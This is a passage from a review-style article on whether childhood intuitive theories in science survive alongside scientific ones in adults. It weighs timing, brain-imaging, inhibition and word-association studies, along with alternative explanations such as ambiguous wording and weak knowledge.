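Even physicists with doctorates were slower and less accurate when a statement about physics contradicted intuition, and the delay was more than twice as long in physics as in biology. This doesn't fit the idea that expertise weakens the old theory. If long practice reduces interference, as the biology professors' results suggested, the physicists' delay should have been shorter in their own field. Their accuracy did not fall any less in physics either. Physics statements took longer to judge in general, but that doesn't explain the longer delay, because the delay was also larger as a proportion of the time for congruent statements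 (18 percent in physics and 9 percent in biology).

Allaire-Duquette and colleagues suggest that advanced knowledge led the physicists to reason more about the physics statements. For example, a physicist who reads that heavy objects fall faster might stop to consider air resistance. In that case, part of the delay would come from knowing more physics and would not be evidence of a childhood theory.

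The statements themselves may also be responsible, because physics statements may produce longer delays in everybody. The researchers did not match the physics and biology statements, and they tested no biologists or non-scientists. In Shtulman and Valcarcel's 2011 study, undergraduates, few of whom were studying science, had an average delay of about 0.37 seconds in the four physics domains (heat, matter, mechanics and waves) and 0.26 seconds in the four biological ones. If non-physicists took the physicists' test and had a longer delay than the physicists on the physics half, expertise might have weakened the old theories after all.

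The scan results were similarly mixed. Across biology and physics combined, incongruent statements produced more frontal activity than congruent ones, including in the lower left prefrontal cortex. The researchers had expected weaker activity in all the control regions for physics than for biology. Only the anterior cingulate matched this prediction, responding more to incongruent statements in biology but not in physics. Because this region is often active when people doubt their answers, Allaire-Duquette and colleagues propose that the physicists held back naive ideas in both fields and were just less sure of their answers in biology. They infer that some naive ideas probably never disappear, but advise considerable caution about reading mental processes from their scans.

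### What does frontal activity mean?

The reason for caution is that these frontal regions are active in many kinds of demanding task. Inferring a mental process from an active region is called reverse inference, and its strength depends on how often the region is active without that process. Suppose, with invented figures, that a region becomes active in 90 percent of tasks that require inhibition and in 70 percent of difficult tasks that do not. A researcher who starts out thinking inhibition as likely as not should, on seeing the activity, raise the probability only from 50 to 56 percent:

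0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.56

If the region were active in only 10 percent of the other tasks, the same observation would raise the probability to 90 percent.

Dumontheil and colleagues give reasons to think the first case is closer to the truth. One review of tasks in which people must refrain from pressing a key attributed most of the frontal activity to attention and working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it. Some researchers think that a broad network, including parts of the frontal lobes, supports structured thinking of all kinds. Others argue that the prefrontal cortex keeps a goal active and strengthens whatever serves it, so competing responses lose without being directly suppressed. In the coat example, the adult would still have the old theory but would concentrate on insulation, and the childhood answer would fade for lack of support,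 without anything holding it back.

*Coexistence of Misconceptions and Scientific Conceptions in Chemistry Professors* (Potvin, Malenfant-Robichaud and colleagues, 2020) tested 17 professors on pairs of statements about chemistry. The professors judged 96 percent of the congruent statements correctly but only 71 percent of the incongruent ones. The analysis of response times and brain activity included only pairs in which a professor had judged both statements correctly, so mistakes could not explain the differences it found. The incongruent statements still took 573 milliseconds longer and produced more activity in both outer frontal areas.

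Potvin and colleagues favour inhibition as the explanation, but they acknowledge that researchers in an earlier study of chemists attributed the frontal activity they found to working memory and the recall of facts. Potvin and colleagues also used a lenient statistical threshold and did not correct for the number of tests. Analysing a brain scan means testing a very large number of tiny volumes separately, and without that correction some will pass by chance.

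Versteeg, Hafkemeijer and colleagues (2020), in *An Understanding of (Mis)Understanders*, did correct for it, and found no support for inhibition when they compared people who understood a concept with people who did not. Students at Leiden University Medical Center watched films of a blood cell passing through a narrowed vessel. Blood speeds up there because the same volume has to pass through a smaller opening, but many people expect it to slow down, as cars do when a road narrows. No brain region was more active in the 20 students who understood that blood speeds up than in the 27 who did not. The students who understood were also no slower on films that showed the misconception than on films of ordinary vessels, so they may have had little to suppress. They judged 42 films of narrowed vessels and could have applied the same rule each time.

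Another comparison in this study shows the problem with reverse inference. Students who understood the concept had more frontal activity when a film showed the misconception than when it showed blood moving steadily through an even vessel. But their frontal activity also rose when blood in an even vessel suddenly changed speed for no reason, which is wrong but isn't a common misconception. The activity may just have come from noticing that something in the film was wrong.

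Dumontheil and colleagues made the most direct check by scanning the same 34 participants, aged 11 to 15, during both science and mathematics problems and tests of inhibition. Some of the problems contradicted intuition. The inhibition tests were a number version of the Stroop task and tasks that required participants to withhold a key press. The counterintuitive problems increased activity in the frontal lobes and in the parietal cortex, towards the upper back of the brain, and these areas partly overlapped with those active during the inhibition tests. Because two tasks can activate the same area in different ways, the researchers also compared the detailed patterns of activity. The patterns matched only in the parietal cortex, in places that usually respond to demands on working memory and visual attention.

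In the adolescents, brain activity during correct answers to counterintuitive problems again differed from activity during intuitive errors only in the parietal cortex. Stavy and Babai made the same comparison in 2010 with university-educated adults, who judged which of two shapes had the longer perimeter, and found frontal activity. Both results may be right, since the adolescents' frontal lobes were still maturing. But the one study that measured inhibition and scientific reasoning in the same brains gives little reason to think they are the same process.

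### After-effects of holding back

If people have just held an idea back, they should also find it harder to use a moment later, an effect psychologists call negative priming. Brookman-Byrne, Mareschal and colleagues (2018), in *Inhibitory control and counterintuitive science and maths reasoning in adolescence*, describe a test of this with arithmetic problems in which the words "more than" suggest addition but the solution requires subtraction (Anna has 12 marbles, 3 more than Ben, so how many does Ben have?). Children, adolescents and adults who had just solved such a problem were slower on the next one if "more than" did call for addition.

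College physics majors have shown a similar effect with the misconception that two locomotives have the same speed when one draws level with the other. The students did worse on an item in which the locomotives were level and had the same speed if it came after an item in which they were level but had different speeds, rather than after a neutral item.

These experiments are better evidence of suppression than the scans, because the second problem is easy and intuition gives the right answer to it. They are not conclusive, though, because people who have just seen an intuitive rule give a wrong answer may check it more carefully on the next problem without ever having suppressed it. The after-effect has also been shown for only a few misconceptions so far.

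### Do people with better control do better?

If people hold back old theories using a general ability, those who have more of it should make fewer intuitive errors. Brookman-Byrne and colleagues tested 90 pupils aged 11 to 15 at an English secondary school. The pupils judged statements about common misconceptions and control statements on related topics, and took several tests of inhibition. In the number version of the Stroop task, they had to report how many digits were on the screen while ignoring which digits they were. In another test, they had to press a key for most coloured squares but not when a blue square followed a yellow one.

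Pupils who lost less time to the conflicting digits were more accurate on the misconceptions. This measure accounted for 5 percent of the variation in accuracy after the researchers allowed for age, general ability and performance on the control statements. Pupils who were better at refraining from a key press took slightly longer over the misconceptions, and this skill accounted for 1 percent of the variation in speed. The researchers had predicted that better inhibition would make pupils faster, but they suggest that it gave pupils more time to think.

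Both links are weak. The statistical procedure selected them from ten measures, so a link could more easily appear by chance, and neither was statistically significant for science or mathematics alone. The pupils also judged only 55 percent of the misconception statements correctly, barely better than guessing. Many had probably not learned the scientific answer, so holding back the wrong one would have helped them little.

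The inhibition account also leaves unclear whether people who are better at suppressing the old theory should answer faster or slower. If suppression either succeeds or fails, they will often give slow, correct answers, while others give fast, wrong ones. If suppression instead weakens the old theory gradually, they should finish suppressing it sooner and answer faster. Until supporters of the account choose between these versions, they can count a link in either direction between inhibition and speed as evidence for it.

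Stricker, Vogel and colleagues (2021), in *Interference between naïve and scientific theories occurs in mathematics*, tested people who knew more of the material, giving 62 university students 196 statements in the same four-way design as the statement-verification task. Among the incongruent statements, for example, "1/10 + 1/10 = 1/5" is true but looks false, and "1/3 + 1/4 = 2/7" is false but looks true to anyone who adds the tops and the bottoms separately. The students were less accurate on incongruent statements in all five areas of mathematics, and slower in all but probability.

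To measure inhibition, the researchers asked students whether a word matched a picture. Rejecting "cat" is harder when the picture shows a dog than when it shows a cup, because cats and dogs are related. Students' performance on the related words did not reliably predict their interference, but their mathematics test scores did (standardised coefficient −0.69). Students with higher scores lost much less accuracy on incongruent statements.

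Knowledge may explain this link without any suppression. The mathematics test and the statements both covered fractions, algebra and geometry, so a student who doesn't know how to add fractions will get those questions wrong on both. The extra time students took on incongruent statements is the better sign of conflict, and no measure of mathematical ability predicted it. The study could also have missed a modest effect of inhibition. With 62 students, it had a 68 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 and a 12 percent chance of detecting one of 0.1. Stricker and colleagues mention that earlier results were also mixed. One study found a link between schoolchildren's inhibition and their answers to counterintuitive problems, while Kelemen, Rottman and Seston found no link between inhibition and accepting unwarranted purpose-based explanations.

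### Noticing a conflict

Before people can deliberately hold an answer back, they have to notice that something is wrong with it. Holstein, Theobald and colleagues (2025), in *Developing Conflict Monitoring Abilities Predict Children's Revision of an Intuitive Theory*, studied this ability in 177 children aged 5 to 9, using data from three experiments at a German natural history museum. The children predicted which of two objects would displace more water when fully submerged, and then saw the answer. Many expected the heavier object to displace more, but the amount of water displaced depends only on the object's size.

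The children took about 0.9 seconds longer over wrong predictions than right ones, and this difference grew with age. After a wrong prediction, their pupils also widened more when they saw the outcome, which is a common sign of surprise. This reaction was clear from the age of seven but not in younger children. When weight had misled children, they were more likely to get the next such problem right if their pupils had widened more at the outcome, though this link only just reached statistical significance. Older children also improved faster over the session.

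These results concern how children learn a new theory rather than how adults suppress an old one, but they suggest that noticing a conflict helps people revise a theory. The children's wrong predictions were slow, which fits less easily with the idea that intuitive errors come quickly when control fails. Holstein and colleagues believe the children hesitated because they sensed a conflict, but acknowledge that some pairs of objects may have been harder to compare.

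### Does anyone have a stable level of interference?

All attempts to link interference with inhibition assume that people differ consistently in how much interference they experience. A 2024 reanalysis of 150 college students' answers from Shtulman and Valcarcel's larger study casts doubt on this. It compared each student's speed and accuracy on congruent and incongruent statements for each of the 50 concepts. If some students were generally worse at holding back old theories, those with a long delay on one concept should tend to have long delays on others. But the average correlation between concepts was only 0.01 for speed and 0.02 for errors.

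Adding up all 50 concepts gives a somewhat steadier score. Its internal consistency was about 0.6 for both speed and errors, on a scale from 0 for pure noise to 1 for perfect consistency. But noise of this kind hides real relationships. The correlation that researchers can expect to observe between two measures is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

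If a test of inhibition were also only 0.6 reliable, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.3. Many tests of inhibition rank people inconsistently, so a study that finds no link with interference may have had little chance of finding one. Low reliability does not explain every negative result, though. Stricker and colleagues' accuracy scores were reliable enough to correlate strongly with mathematical ability, so if noise hid a link with inhibition there, most of it probably came from the inhibition test.

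The low correlations also bear on whether people hold whole theories or separate pieces of knowledge. If they hold whole theories, a student's delays should correlate within a domain. But sorting the concepts into physics, biology, astronomy and mathematics explained the students' results no better than treating them all alike. These categories are broad, however, and a student could hold a coherent theory of heat that has nothing to do with waves. Stable differences may also exist within a narrow topic, as Rissman and Liu found for plants and natural objects.

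None of this casts doubt on the average effect. Suppose that incongruent statements slow everyone down by 0.4 seconds, and that chance makes each answer a little faster or slower. Over many people and statements the chance variations cancel out, so every large study would find a delay of about 0.4 seconds. Yet no test could rank people by their delay, because everyone's delay is the same. A similar pattern appears in other tasks, such as the flanker task, in which people respond to a symbol in the middle of a display while ignoring conflicting symbols on either side. The conflict slows people down in study after study, but the size of an individual's delay is often inconsistent.

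## Could adults answer slowly without holding the old theory?

Delays, mistakes and inconsistent answers are the main evidence that people keep two accounts of the same thing, as Shtulman (2026) acknowledges in *When do rich and noisy experiences yield one memory representation or two?* But an adult could hesitate over "air has weight" for reasons unrelated to a childhood theory. The words may seldom appear together, the sentence may have two meanings, or the adult may never have properly learned the science. Some researchers also doubt that people store theories of any kind.

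### Word association

Most people judge "cows drink milk" to be true, although cows drink water. They make this mistake because they so often see or hear "cow" and "milk" together, so a childhood theory of cows isn't needed to explain it. Conversely, if people rarely see or hear "air" and "weight" together, they may be slow to confirm that air has weight, even when the scientific theory of matter is the only one they hold.

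Shtulman and Legare (2020), in *Competing Explanations of Competing Explanations*, compared this account with the idea that two theories compete. In their study, 134 undergraduates each judged 400 statements about life and matter, such as "algae reproduce" and "heat is composed of matter". As in earlier studies, the students were slower and less accurate on incongruent statements.

To measure association, the researchers searched a database of millions of English-language documents. For each statement, they found the documents that mentioned its subject and counted how many also contained the main word of its predicate. For example, 196 of the 14,218 documents that mentioned crocodiles, or about 1.4 percent, also contained "alive".

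To measure the influence of the childhood theory, the researchers had the same students rate things on a five-point scale. For the statements about life, students rated whether each thing moves on its own, has goals and senses its surroundings. For those about matter, they rated whether it can be seen, felt and lifted. Each student rated only things that had not appeared in their own set of statements.

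| Statement | Correct | Average time | Average rating | Documents that also contain "alive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crocodiles are alive (true) | 100% | 745 ms | 4.8 | 1.38% |
| Grass is alive (true) | 88% | 824 ms | 2.8 | 0.52% |
| Tables are alive (false) | 100% | 903 ms | 1.1 | 0.18% |
| Fire is alive (false) | 77% | 1,191 ms | 2.2 | 0.61% |

A high rating or a strong association should make people more likely to answer "true", which helps when the statement is true, as with crocodiles, and hurts when it is false, as with fire. The researchers therefore analysed true and false statements separately and then averaged the results. The ratings explained 35 percent of the variation between statements in accuracy and 26 percent of the variation in speed. Association explained 10 percent of the variation in accuracy and 5 percent in speed. These figures hardly changed when the researchers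 allowed for the overlap between the two measures, so association seems to make a small contribution of its own.

However, the comparison favoured the ratings, because they came from the same students who judged the statements, while the measure of association came from documents written by strangers. Shtulman and Legare point out that the count also ignores word order, so it would be the same for "the sun revolves around the earth" and "the earth revolves around the sun". People may also associate things through images or memories that rarely appear in print. Only 0.6 percent of the documents that mentioned "sun" also contained "alive", but someone who pictures the sun crossing the sky may still link the two. A better measure of association might explain more.

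The ratings also may not measure a childhood theory. In the sample that Shtulman and Legare print, animals score 4.8 or 4.9 and plants between 2.8 and 3.5. Among true statements about life, the ratings therefore mostly separate animals from plants, and any other difference between the two would predict the results about as well. One such difference, as in the earlier experiments with plants, is that animals are more typical living things. The students also rated petunias slightly above fire for moving on their own, which a child who equates life with visible motion would not do. They gave the ratings after judging hundreds of statements about life and matter, so their knowledge of biology may have affected their answers.

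Time pressure may also matter. Shtulman and Legare cite an experiment by Bright and Feeney in which people judged arguments such as "mice have this disease, therefore squirrels have it". Under time pressure, the strength of association between the animals predicted people's judgments better than whether the animals belonged to the same biological group. Without time pressure, the reverse was true. Shtulman and Legare say their students worked at their own speed, but they had told the students to answer as quickly as possible. The ratings still predicted more, although a strict time limit might have changed that.

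The experiment makes it unlikely that word association causes most of the delay, but it does not rule out typicality.

### Statements with two meanings

When people say something has weight, they usually mean it feels heavy. In physics, weight is the pull of gravity on a mass, and air has it too. A student who knows both meanings may hesitate over "air has weight" while working out which one the researchers intend, without believing anything false about air.

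"A moving bullet loses force" is an especially doubtful item. Shtulman and Valcarcel scored it as false because in physics a force is an interaction between objects, not something a bullet carries. But in ordinary English the force of a bullet is how hard it hits, and a bullet that slows down hits less hard. This ordinary sense of "force" is close to what physicists call momentum. A physicist who read the sentence that way could press "true" without believing in impetus.

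In a survey reported in *The Vocabulary of Introductory Physics and its Implications for Learning Physics*, 64 percent of students apparently could not distinguish the everyday meaning of "force" from its meaning in physics. Physics textbooks also describe force in different ways, and *Never at rest* (2015) suggests that this may confuse students as much as everyday speech does.

Some people who press "true" for the bullet statement may still have a real misconception. *How substance-based ontologies for gravity can be productive* (2013) reviews research in which novices appear to treat force as a kind of substance that an object can have, pass on and gradually lose. A student with this idea would also press "true", so researchers cannot tell from the answer alone whether a student has the misconception or was using ordinary English.

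"Humans are descended from chimpanzees" is false because the two share a common ancestor, but someone who knows this might take "chimpanzees" loosely to mean some earlier ape. The belief is also probably not an untaught theory, since a child who has never heard of evolution has no reason to think that people come from chimpanzees. It more likely comes from a half-remembered lesson, or from pictures of an ape standing up and turning into a man. An adult who hesitates over the statement may be recalling a muddled version of the science.

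Other items are open to similar complaints. Shtulman and Valcarcel counted "being cold can make a person sick" as false because germs cause infections, but prolonged cold causes hypothermia.

Ambiguity cannot explain the whole effect, because many of the statements, such as "1/13 is greater than 1/30" and "Coral is alive," have only one reasonable meaning. Fractions produced the longest delay of the ten domains in the 2011 study.

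Shtulman and Legare reply to the objection by pointing out that scientists show the delay too, but this reply is weak because scientists also speak ordinary English. A more informative test is to make the scientific meaning prominent and see whether the delay disappears. Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, did this with 100 undergraduates, who saw either a picture or a plain cross before each statement. For statements about weight, one group saw diagrams with arrows for gravity and another saw dumbbells and scales. Students who saw the scientific pictures were somewhat more accurate than the others but no faster.

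If uncertainty about the intended meaning had caused the whole delay, the scientific pictures should have removed it. Choosing between meanings may still have caused part of it. Students who saw only the cross took 140 milliseconds longer over incongruent statements than congruent ones, while those who saw the everyday pictures took 103 milliseconds longer. Shtulman and Young suggest that students who saw no picture deliberated longer because they had no cue to the intended meaning. If that is right, about a quarter of these students' delay came from interpreting the sentence. Some of the rest could have too, because a person who knows which meaning is intended may still think of the other one first.

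### Students who never learned the science

Two theories can coexist only in a person who has learned both. Students in the 2011 study scored at chance level on evolution and mechanics, which suggests that many of them had not learned both.

Shtulman and Valcarcel argued that students who simply relied on the childhood theory would feel no conflict, and so would show a smaller delay in the domains that people learn late. They reported a larger delay in those domains, but their averages for the separate domains do not support this finding.

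Removing the wrong answers helps more, but how much depends on what students do when they don't know the science. Suppose that they guess, and so are right half the time. If a fraction *k* of students know the answer, the proportion of correct answers is

*p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2

and the share of those correct answers that come from knowledge is

(2*p* − 1)/*p*

In mechanics, where half the answers were correct, this share is zero. In physiology, where 71 percent were correct, it is 59 percent. If 92 percent of answers are correct, it rises to 91 percent.

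Correct answers are hardest to interpret when students who don't know the science guess, because some guesses will be right. If these students always follow the childhood theory instead, they get every incongruent statement wrong, and all the correct answers come from students who know the science. At 50 percent accuracy, the correct answers could therefore all reflect knowledge or all be guesses. Response times for correct answers are much better evidence in domains where people make few mistakes. In Shtulman and Legare's experiment, students judged more than 80 percent of statements correctly for 16 of the 18 predicates, and the delay still appeared among correct answers.

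A student who answers correctly without guessing may only have memorised a fact, such as that the Earth revolves around the sun, and be unable to use it to explain anything. People may also be slow to retrieve facts they seldom use, even when no earlier belief interferes. Shtulman and Legare found some support for this. Students who had taken more science and mathematics courses were faster on incongruent statements, but not on congruent ones. The correlation was only about 0.2, so the number of courses accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in speed between students.

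In their second experiment, Shtulman and Young gave 138 students a seven-minute lesson on either life or matter. The lesson set out the scientific criteria and corrected the usual misconceptions. Accuracy on incongruent statements in the subject taught rose from 81 to 92 percent, even though the statements covered different things before and after the lesson. The extra time students needed for incongruent statements fell slightly, but by no more than in the subject they had not studied, so practice with the task probably explains that drop.

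This makes simple ignorance a less likely cause of the delay. Lack of practice could still explain it, because students may be slow to use knowledge they have just acquired or revised. That explanation is less likely for the biology professors who hesitated over plants.

### Could there be no stored theory at all?

All these explanations assume that adults store a scientific theory, and disagree about whether they also store the old one. Myers and Chater (2026) reject the assumption in *Is the “Theory-theory” of Understanding a Mistake?*, a response to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*. In that paper, Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) argue that scientists usually believe they understand more than they do, even about something as familiar as fitting a straight line to data. Myers and Chater go further and argue that understanding does not consist of having theories in the head.

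Myers and Chater argue that people improvise an answer to the question in front of them, using whatever the situation brings to mind. Their evidence is that people are inconsistent. Judgments change from one occasion to the next, and intuitions contradict each other in physics, ethics and economics. The usual explanation is that people have a coherent theory but apply it imperfectly, as someone who knows arithmetic can still add up a bill wrongly. Myers and Chater think the inconsistency is too deep to explain this way.

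Myers and Chater locate the coherence of scientific theories in equations, textbooks and computer models, which people build and consult. Being able to write down a tidy theory tempts people to suppose that their own thinking has the same form. Myers and Chater also point to artificial intelligence, where programs built from explicit rules proved brittle, while modern systems that learn from large numbers of examples perform flexibly without explicit, unified theories.

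On this view, an adult who hesitates over "coats produce heat" is putting together an answer from memories of feeling warm in a coat, a lesson about insulation and perhaps the phrase "a warm coat", rather than choosing between two stored theories. The childhood answer still comes easily because the experiences that first led to it are still available. "Persistence" would then mean that the same circumstances keep leading people to the same mistake. The mistake could return throughout life, and perhaps in Alzheimer's disease, without anyone having stored the childhood theory in between.

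This would explain why a student's delay on one concept barely predicts their delay on another, but so would other things, such as unreliable measurement. Shtulman and Lombrozo caution that inconsistent answers can also come from alternating between two coherent theories. The comparison with artificial intelligence is not decisive either, because a system without explicit rules could still have an organised internal model of its subject. Myers and Chater's article is a short commentary with no new experiment, and they do not discuss the timing studies.

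Motz, Magliano and colleagues (2026) take a position between the two sides in *What Understanding Is For*. They draw on research on reading comprehension and describe understanding as building a model of a particular situation from one's knowledge, the context and one's purpose. On this view, an adult would build a temporary model for each question about the coat, but would use lasting knowledge to build it. Some of that knowledge could date from childhood even if no complete childhood theory survives.

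### Children who agree with both

In timing studies, researchers infer from a delay that the old idea survives. They can also give people statements from both accounts and see whether they accept both kinds. Schneider and Hardy did this in *Profiles of Inconsistent Knowledge in Children’s Pathways of Conceptual Change*, reanalysing tests of 161 German third-graders, averaging nine years old, on why things float or sink. The children could tick as many answers to each question as they liked, including contradictory ones.

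The answers included misconceptions (a small stone floats because it is light), everyday ideas that work fairly well (wood floats and iron sinks because of what they are made of) and scientific explanations based on density or the upward push of the water. Most of the children then took an eight-lesson course on the subject, while 36 did not. Both groups took the test again about a week after the course and a year later.

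Schneider and Hardy used a statistical method that groups children with similar patterns of answers. Children in one group scored above average for all three kinds of answer. This group made up 34 percent of the sample before the course, 25 percent just after it and 20 percent a year later. About 9 percent of the children started with mostly misconceptions and joined this group by accepting more of the other ideas without giving up the misconceptions. They still had this mixture a year later.

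Children who tend to agree with everything would produce the same pattern. Schneider and Hardy give two reasons to doubt that this tendency explains the results. The children's ticked answers correlated with explanations they gave in their own words, and the mixed pattern became less common over time, especially among children who took the course. Neither reason is conclusive, because the correlations were modest, mostly between 0.25 and 0.42, and lessons may also teach children to tick answers more carefully.

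Calling the mixed group "above average" on both measures can also mislead, because these children accepted considerably more misconceptions than the average child but only somewhat more scientific explanations. They scored 56 for misconceptions and 52 for scientific explanations. The researchers had scaled the scores to have an average of 50 and a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, of 7.

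Even so, the results suggest that learning a scientific idea does not automatically remove the ideas it contradicts, and this conclusion does not depend on interpreting hesitation. They provide less evidence about whether the children held theories. In *The Co-Existence of Naïve and Scientific Concepts in Learning and Development*, Schneider, Vosniadou and colleagues (2013) note that any conclusion follows logically from a contradiction, and ask whether knowledge that contradicts itself still counts as a theory. A child might keep two coherent theories apart, or might have a loose collection of statements, as one would expect if knowledge comes in pieces. Total scores for each kind of answer do not distinguish these possibilities. The children were also still learning, so the results may not apply to adults who firmly reject the misconceptions.

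### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers need to test situations in which the explanations here imply different results. Every explanation allows for a delay on familiar statements, so more experiments that show one would not establish which explanation is correct.

| Test | If the childhood theory survives | If another explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Describe a new plant and give it an invented name | People are slow to call it alive | No delay, if the cause is the history of the words |
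| State exactly which meaning of a word is intended | The delay remains | The delay mostly disappears, if the cause is ambiguity |
| Add equally unfamiliar facts that contradict no childhood idea | Incongruent statements are slower than these facts | Both are equally slow, if the cause is weak knowledge |
| Put the same problem in several different settings | The same mistake recurs | The mistakes change with the setting, if people improvise |

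Shtulman and Young came close to the first test when they used new statements after the lesson, but those statements were about things with familiar names, such as seaweed. Even an invented plant would be a less typical living thing than a tiger, so a delay would not prove that a theory caused it.

Mistakes on new problems would be stronger evidence, particularly if only the childhood theory leads to them. Suppose a ball rolls through a curved tube lying flat on a table. Someone who thinks the tube gives the ball a curving impetus should expect it to keep curving after it comes out, while in Newton's mechanics it goes straight. Neither word association nor an ambiguous sentence would lead people to draw the curved path. But this mistake would show that the childhood theory coexists with Newton's only if the people who made it could also solve ordinary mechanics problems and explain their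 solutions. If the same people also made the matching mistake about a ball swung on a string and then released, one theory would be a better explanation than two separate slips.

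## Why would an early theory survive, and can teaching remove it?

Several things could keep a childhood theory going after years of schooling. The idea that the sun circles the Earth comes before the scientific one and is simpler. The sky seems to confirm it every day, and people go on speaking of sunrise and sunset. It may also rest on expectations that people are born with. These causes usually occur together, so it would not help to show once more that adults hesitate over the sun. Each cause does predict something that the others do not:

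| Possible cause | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| The theory came first | Of two equally simple and useful ideas, the one people learned first interferes more |
| It is simpler | A simple idea interferes even in people who learned a more complicated one before it |
| Daily life confirms it | Interference is weaker in people whose surroundings contradict the theory |
| Language repeats it | Interference is weaker among speakers whose language lacks the misleading phrases |
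| It rests on innate expectations | Infants already have the expectation, and interference hardly varies with culture or experience |

Researchers have made few of these comparisons. Order and simplicity are especially hard to separate, because nobody can bring up children on Newton's mechanics and introduce them to impetus at 15. (With an artificial network, researchers can choose which lesson comes first.)

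Ideas that people learn from others, such as belief in witchcraft, can also persist beside scientific ones. Shtulman and Lombrozo describe a study in which Legare and Gelman asked Sesotho-speaking adults in South Africa what might have caused a hypothetical case of AIDS. Most accepted both biological causes, such as unprotected sex, and supernatural ones, such as witchcraft, although they understood well how the disease spreads. Some may have seen no contradiction, since a person can believe that a virus caused the illness and that witchcraft explains why the virus reached this victim.

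### Is the old theory still useful?

Shtulman and Lombrozo consider four explanations for the survival of unscientific theories. One is that people have only partly replaced them. Scientists' delays are evidence that this explanation is incomplete. Shtulman and Lombrozo also doubt that learners lose an old concept each time they gain a new one, because the two theories' concepts do not correspond one to one.

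The old theory might also be a useless leftover, like the human tailbone. In one version of this account, children's theories grow out of core knowledge, an innate set of basic concepts such as object, agent and number. If core knowledge stays the same throughout life, it might preserve the theories that grew from it. Shtulman and Lombrozo reply that many intuitive theories depend on concepts no newborn has, such as species and planet. They add that the brain tends to prune connections it does not use.

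The reply works better for some theories than for others. The idea that something is alive if it moves by itself is much closer to an innate concept, that of an agent, than any theory of the planets is. People use their core knowledge constantly, so pruning would not remove it.

A third explanation is that science lessons might change only slow, deliberate thinking (System 2) and leave fast, associative thinking (System 1) as it was. Shtulman and Lombrozo object that intuitive theories are more than associations, because they have their own logic and often resemble theories that Aristotle, Ptolemy or Lamarck reached by reasoning. But a theory first worked out by reasoning could still become a fast habit, so this objection does not settle how adults use intuitive theories.

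Shtulman and Lombrozo favour the explanation that people keep old theories because they remain useful. A person using an intuitive theory of evolution can explain the giraffe's long neck just by seeing how it helps the giraffe. An explanation by natural selection requires facts about ancestral giraffes, their genes and the disadvantages of a long neck, and most of these facts are unknown. Many people also treat a thermostat as a valve, as if a higher setting made heat come out faster. In fact, a thermostat compares the room's temperature with the chosen one and switches the heating on or off. Someone repairing the system needs the correct account, but the valve theory often works well enough for keeping a house warm.

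The brain often keeps several ways of doing the same thing. People judge distance by comparing the views from their two eyes, by perspective, and by how quickly objects shift in view as the viewer moves. They keep the less informative cues even when they have better ones.

Usefulness combines some of the causes in the table, since a theory is useful partly because it is simple and fits daily life. But almost any surviving belief can look useful in hindsight. For example, an adult seems to gain nothing from thinking that 1/30 is larger than 1/13, yet a supporter could answer that the useful part is the general rule that bigger numbers mean more, and that fractions merely trigger it. To test the account, researchers would need to measure usefulness separately from persistence, for example by comparing householders with heating engineers, who have much less use for the valve theory. Shtulman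 and Lombrozo also acknowledge that keeping two theories can cause conflict as often as it saves effort, and that nobody has explained how people coordinate them.

### What experience keeps teaching

Some evidence points to daily experience as a cause. Many people, including university physics students, think that heavy objects fall faster than light ones even without air. According to the review *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience*, people still think so when they can handle the real objects before predicting their speed. In another experiment, people watched simulations of wooden and polystyrene spheres falling about two metres. They judged impossibly high speeds natural for the wooden spheres and impossibly low speeds natural for the polystyrene ones.

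One proposed source of the belief is the feeling of holding things. A heavy object presses harder on the hand, so people may assume that it would also fall faster. If so, carrying shopping home would reinforce the belief even when people don't see anything fall.

Experience can also produce errors that look like signs of a surviving early theory. Shtulman and Lombrozo cite a finding that adults' estimates of the distances between cities fit a flat Earth better than a round one. But people mostly learn where cities are from flat maps, and would probably make the same mistake even if they had never believed the Earth was flat.

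Shtulman and Young set out two views of how lasting the conflict between theories should be. It may persist like a visual illusion, which looks the same however often someone measures the lines. Or it may depend on what people see and hear. For example, they see that animals move and plants do not, and they hear different words for the same biological process in animals and in plants. On the second view, interference should vary between languages and ways of life. Comparing farmers with office workers, or speakers of languages that describe plants differently, would help decide between the two views.

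### Does an old theory fade?

If early theories fade with disuse, they should interfere least in subjects where people changed their minds longest ago. The 2011 statement-verification results fit this prediction in accuracy, though not clearly in speed. But the difference in accuracy could have other causes. The old theory may be as strong as ever while the new one has grown stronger through years of use, or fewer students may have learned the later subjects. A single test can't separate these possibilities. Researchers would have to follow people for years after they had learned a theory well, and compare those who kept using it with those who didn't. Interference should shrink in both groups if the old theory fades merely because people have stopped believing it, but mainly in those who use the new theory if that theory has to gain strength.

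### A mistake that grows with physics lessons

A misconception that begins at school can also persist. Potvin, Chastenay and colleagues (2023), in *An understanding of falling bodies across schooling and experience*, tested 953 people in Québec, from primary pupils to university physics teachers. Many pupils learn from the story of Galileo that all objects fall at the same rate. That is true in a vacuum. In air, drag slows a falling object, and its downward acceleration is

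*a* = *g* − *ρCAv*² / (2*m*)

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *ρ* the density of the air, *C* a number that depends on the object's shape, *A* its cross-sectional area, *v* its speed and *m* its mass. If two balls have the same size and shape, drag reduces the heavier one's acceleration by less, so it lands first.

Over a short drop the difference is usually too small to see, but over a long one it can be large. A tennis ball, treated as a smooth sphere, would take roughly 16 seconds to fall 350 metres, while a ball of the same size and ten times the mass would take about 9. A large wooden ball also lands before a small one, because mass grows with the cube of the radius and cross-sectional area only with the square.

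In the experiment, a person on top of a 100-storey building released two objects, and participants pressed a key to show which would land first or that both would land together. The objects were metal and wooden balls of two sizes, ordinary tennis balls, tennis balls filled with metal, and feathers. Some of the 60 drops took place on Earth and others on the Moon, where there is no air. Potvin and colleagues then counted how often each person's answers matched various simple ideas, and compared the results with the person's level of training:

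| Answers | Change with training | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Match "the heavier object lands first" | Fewer | −0.32 |
| Match "everything lands together" | More | 0.37 |
| Correct on the Moon | More | 0.34 |
| Correct on Earth | Fewer | −0.27 |

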